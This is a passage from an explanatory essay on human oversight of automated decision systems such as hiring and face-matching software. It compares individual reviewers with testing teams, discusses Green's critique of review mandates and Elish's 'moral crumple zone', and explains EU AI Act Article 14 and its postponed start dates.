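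It is unclear whose reasons a system has to track. If tracking only meant doing what the designers want, the hiring program written by Ines's prejudiced designer would pass, because it responds perfectly to that designer's reasons. The word "moral" suggests a stricter test, in which the program must respond to reasons the designers ought to have, such as how well each applicant could do the job. The program fails that test, as it should. But someone has to decide which reasons are relevant, and people who disagree about what makes discrimination wrong will disagree about that too.

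Tracking can also fail after a system is in use, as it did for the careful designer's program when the job market changed. Such a program stays under control only if somebody keeps checking it.

### One reviewer or one testing team?

If a company's hiring program scores 960 applications a day, one reviewer working an eight-hour shift has thirty seconds to approve or reverse each result.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they looked for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrated on borderline cases. Faas and colleagues ran only four small workshops to find out what overseers need, so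 their findings are evidence of how the work feels, not of how many errors people catch.

A second company uses the same program without a reviewer. A team there compares the program's results by sex, race and age before release, repeats the comparison every month, and can withdraw it.

| | Reviewer with thirty seconds | Team that tests and can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can reverse one result but not change the rule | Can change the rule or stop using it |
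| Epistemic access | Sees one application at a time | Sees rates for each group but few personal details |
| Self-control | Likely to lose concentration during the shift | Has time to think and discuss |
| Fitting intentions | May care most about keeping up | May care most about releasing the product |
| Tracking | Can correct an occasional result that ignores a good reason | Can find and fix a rule that ignores one |
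| Tracing | Leads to someone with little real control | Leads to people who knew the results and chose to go ahead |

*The conditions of Sterz and colleagues and of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, applied to two invented companies.*

The team is much better placed than a reviewer to find discrimination. Nobody can tell from Ines's application that the program invites more men than equally qualified women. A reviewer who spent thirty seconds on each of the 200 applications to her firm would take an hour and forty minutes and might still see no sign of a problem, while the team could find the difference in an afternoon.

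The team still needs enough cases. If only 20 men and 20 women had applied, a result of 12 men and 8 women could easily have been due to chance. Small groups, such as disabled applicants over 60, may never provide enough data for a reliable comparison. The team can also miss a difference it doesn't look for, such as the one between Black women and Black men in the British face searches.

The power to withdraw a system does little good if nobody is willing to use it. The British police chiefs who restored the lower face-matching threshold had enough power and knowledge to reduce the bias, but they prioritized investigative leads.

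Sterz and colleagues don't count engineering decisions in themselves as oversight, although they think their conditions for effective oversight could apply to many other roles. The engineering team's work doesn't remove every reason to involve a person. Someone is still needed to notice that one applicant's employment gap came from nursing a dying parent, and to hear that applicant's appeal.

### When the reviewer becomes the excuse

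Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses high-risk AI. Washington State lets agencies use facial recognition for some high-impact decisions only if those decisions are subject to "meaningful human review".

Green's first objection is that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. The second is that the policies therefore make bad programs easier to use. Suppose a law lets a welfare agency use a program that makes too many mistakes, as long as an official reviews each result. The official can't catch most of the mistakes, but the agency can now say that its system has a safeguard, and the public worries less about the program. When it harms someone, the agency and the software company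 can blame the official who approved the result.

The social workers in Colorado and the recruiters in Denmark seemed to improve on what software would have done alone, so the claim that people can't oversee automated systems looks too general. But Green's second objection still applies whenever a law accepts human review as a safeguard without evidence that similar reviewers can catch errors in a similar system.

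Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would first have to justify in writing its use of an algorithm and give evidence that any human oversight would work. It could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval. If the algorithm violated fundamental rights, the agency could not justify its use by adding human oversight.

One difficulty with Green's rule is that an agency may not be able to tell how its staff will use a program until they try it. The Colorado researchers needed a randomised trial to learn what effect their score had. A workable version of the rule would have to allow limited trials, with safeguards for the people in them, before wider use is approved.

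#### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines high-profile accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to an account of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, the nearest human operator in a complex automated system may absorb the blame and protect the system. The operator is the easiest person to find, but has limited control over what the system does. Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone".

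In 2018, for example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver deserved some of the blame. But Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and it expected one person to stay alert through hours in which nothing usually happened, which Sterz and colleagues would describe as a threat to self-control.

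Unlike a responsibility gap, which leaves no one to blame, a crumple zone puts the blame on the wrong person. Companies and armies can turn a gap into a crumple zone by adding a powerless human. Sterz and colleagues' account helps explain why this is unfair, since the conditions that make an overseer responsible are also conditions for being effective. The reviewer with thirty seconds per application is not to blame for a pattern that no single application could reveal, but could still deserve blame for approving a rejection that clearly stated that the program had opened the wrong file.

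People in this position seem to notice that they lack control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker connection between themselves and a drone crash than participants who had one. These are participants' own perceptions, and a court or a newspaper may judge their connection to the crash differently. *Don't blame me* also suggests that overseers may need less knowledge and influence if the aim is only to improve performance. That is doubtful, because reviewers with no useful knowledge of their own have often failed to improve performance.

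#### Taking the reviewer away

An organisation that removes reviewers because they catch few errors and take unfair blame could leave people with nobody to turn to. Green warns against simply leaving governments to depend on algorithms, and notes that people often receive no notice of an automated decision and no real chance to inspect or challenge it. When Arkansas took the decision about care hours away from nurses, the nurse at a client's bedside could no longer change the result.

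This is a good argument for keeping people who can hear appeals, but it doesn't justify a hurried check of every case. Suppose a council's program makes 10,000 decisions a year. Checking each one for thirty seconds would take about 83 hours. If 200 people appeal, the same 83 hours would allow 25 minutes for each appeal, long enough to read the file and phone the person. The appeal would be another pseudo-option unless the official also had the authority to change the result and access to the program's reasons.

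Appeals also have a weakness, because people can only appeal if they know that something went wrong. Mrs Smith never sees the summary that left out her fall, and Ines gets the same email as everyone else. People who are ill, busy or unused to dealing with officials may also be less likely to complain. If those people belong mostly to one group, a council that corrected every justified appeal could still leave that group worse off. The council would need both the appeals and the comparison by group.

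### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

EU law requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for hiring, credit, education and policing. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers (usually the developer or the company that sells the system under its own name) to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination.

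The system must allow overseers, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene or stop it safely.

Article 14 covers much of Sterz and colleagues' list. Being able to override and stop the system gives overseers causal power, and the requirements about understanding improve their knowledge. Article 14 has no direct equivalent of fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues add that it mentions understanding a system's output but not its input, although an overseer may need to understand both. A recruiter can interpret Ines's score correctly and still not know that it depends on her career gap.

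Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each result, so someone who watches and can intervene may be enough. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must confirm it separately. Policing, migration, border control and asylum are among the areas where a false match can do the most harm, but EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check there if they consider it disproportionate.

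#### Who has to deal with automation bias?

The AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. It is the only cognitive bias the Act names, although overseers have others. For example, a recruiter may prefer people of the same nationality, whatever the software recommends.

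Under the Act, providers must design the system so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division of duties doesn't match the causes of the bias, which include the overseer's motivation and how an organisation arranges the work, as well as the system's design. For example, a provider can display a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how much time the overseer has, and Article 14 sets no minimum.

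The Commission's own experiment suggests that awareness of automation bias may not achieve much. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly, but they recognize that this would be hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer relied too much on a system, an authority would often need to know the right decision, which nobody knows in many cases. They suggest that the Act's technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

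Overseers also need to know what counts as unfair. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which kinds or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable. Developers and deployers have to work that out from discrimination law or decide for themselves.

#### A later start

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

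| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit, education and policing | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed and don't depend on when the standards appear, so companies shouldn't plan on another extension.

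The same amendments make it easier to test for bias. They let deployers of high-risk systems, as well as providers, use sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health to detect and correct bias, when this is strictly necessary and they follow safeguards. This would help a company that wanted to compare its program's results by race, but the new permission doesn't require deployers to make the comparison.

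Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The exemption covers every copy of a model, including those sold after that date. If Ines's firm bought a hiring program in 2029, Article 14 might not apply to it, as long as the provider had sold the first copy before December 2027 and hadn't significantly changed the design since. A provider that significantly redesigned the program to remove its bias against women would lose the exemption, though discrimination law would apply whether or not it removed the bias.
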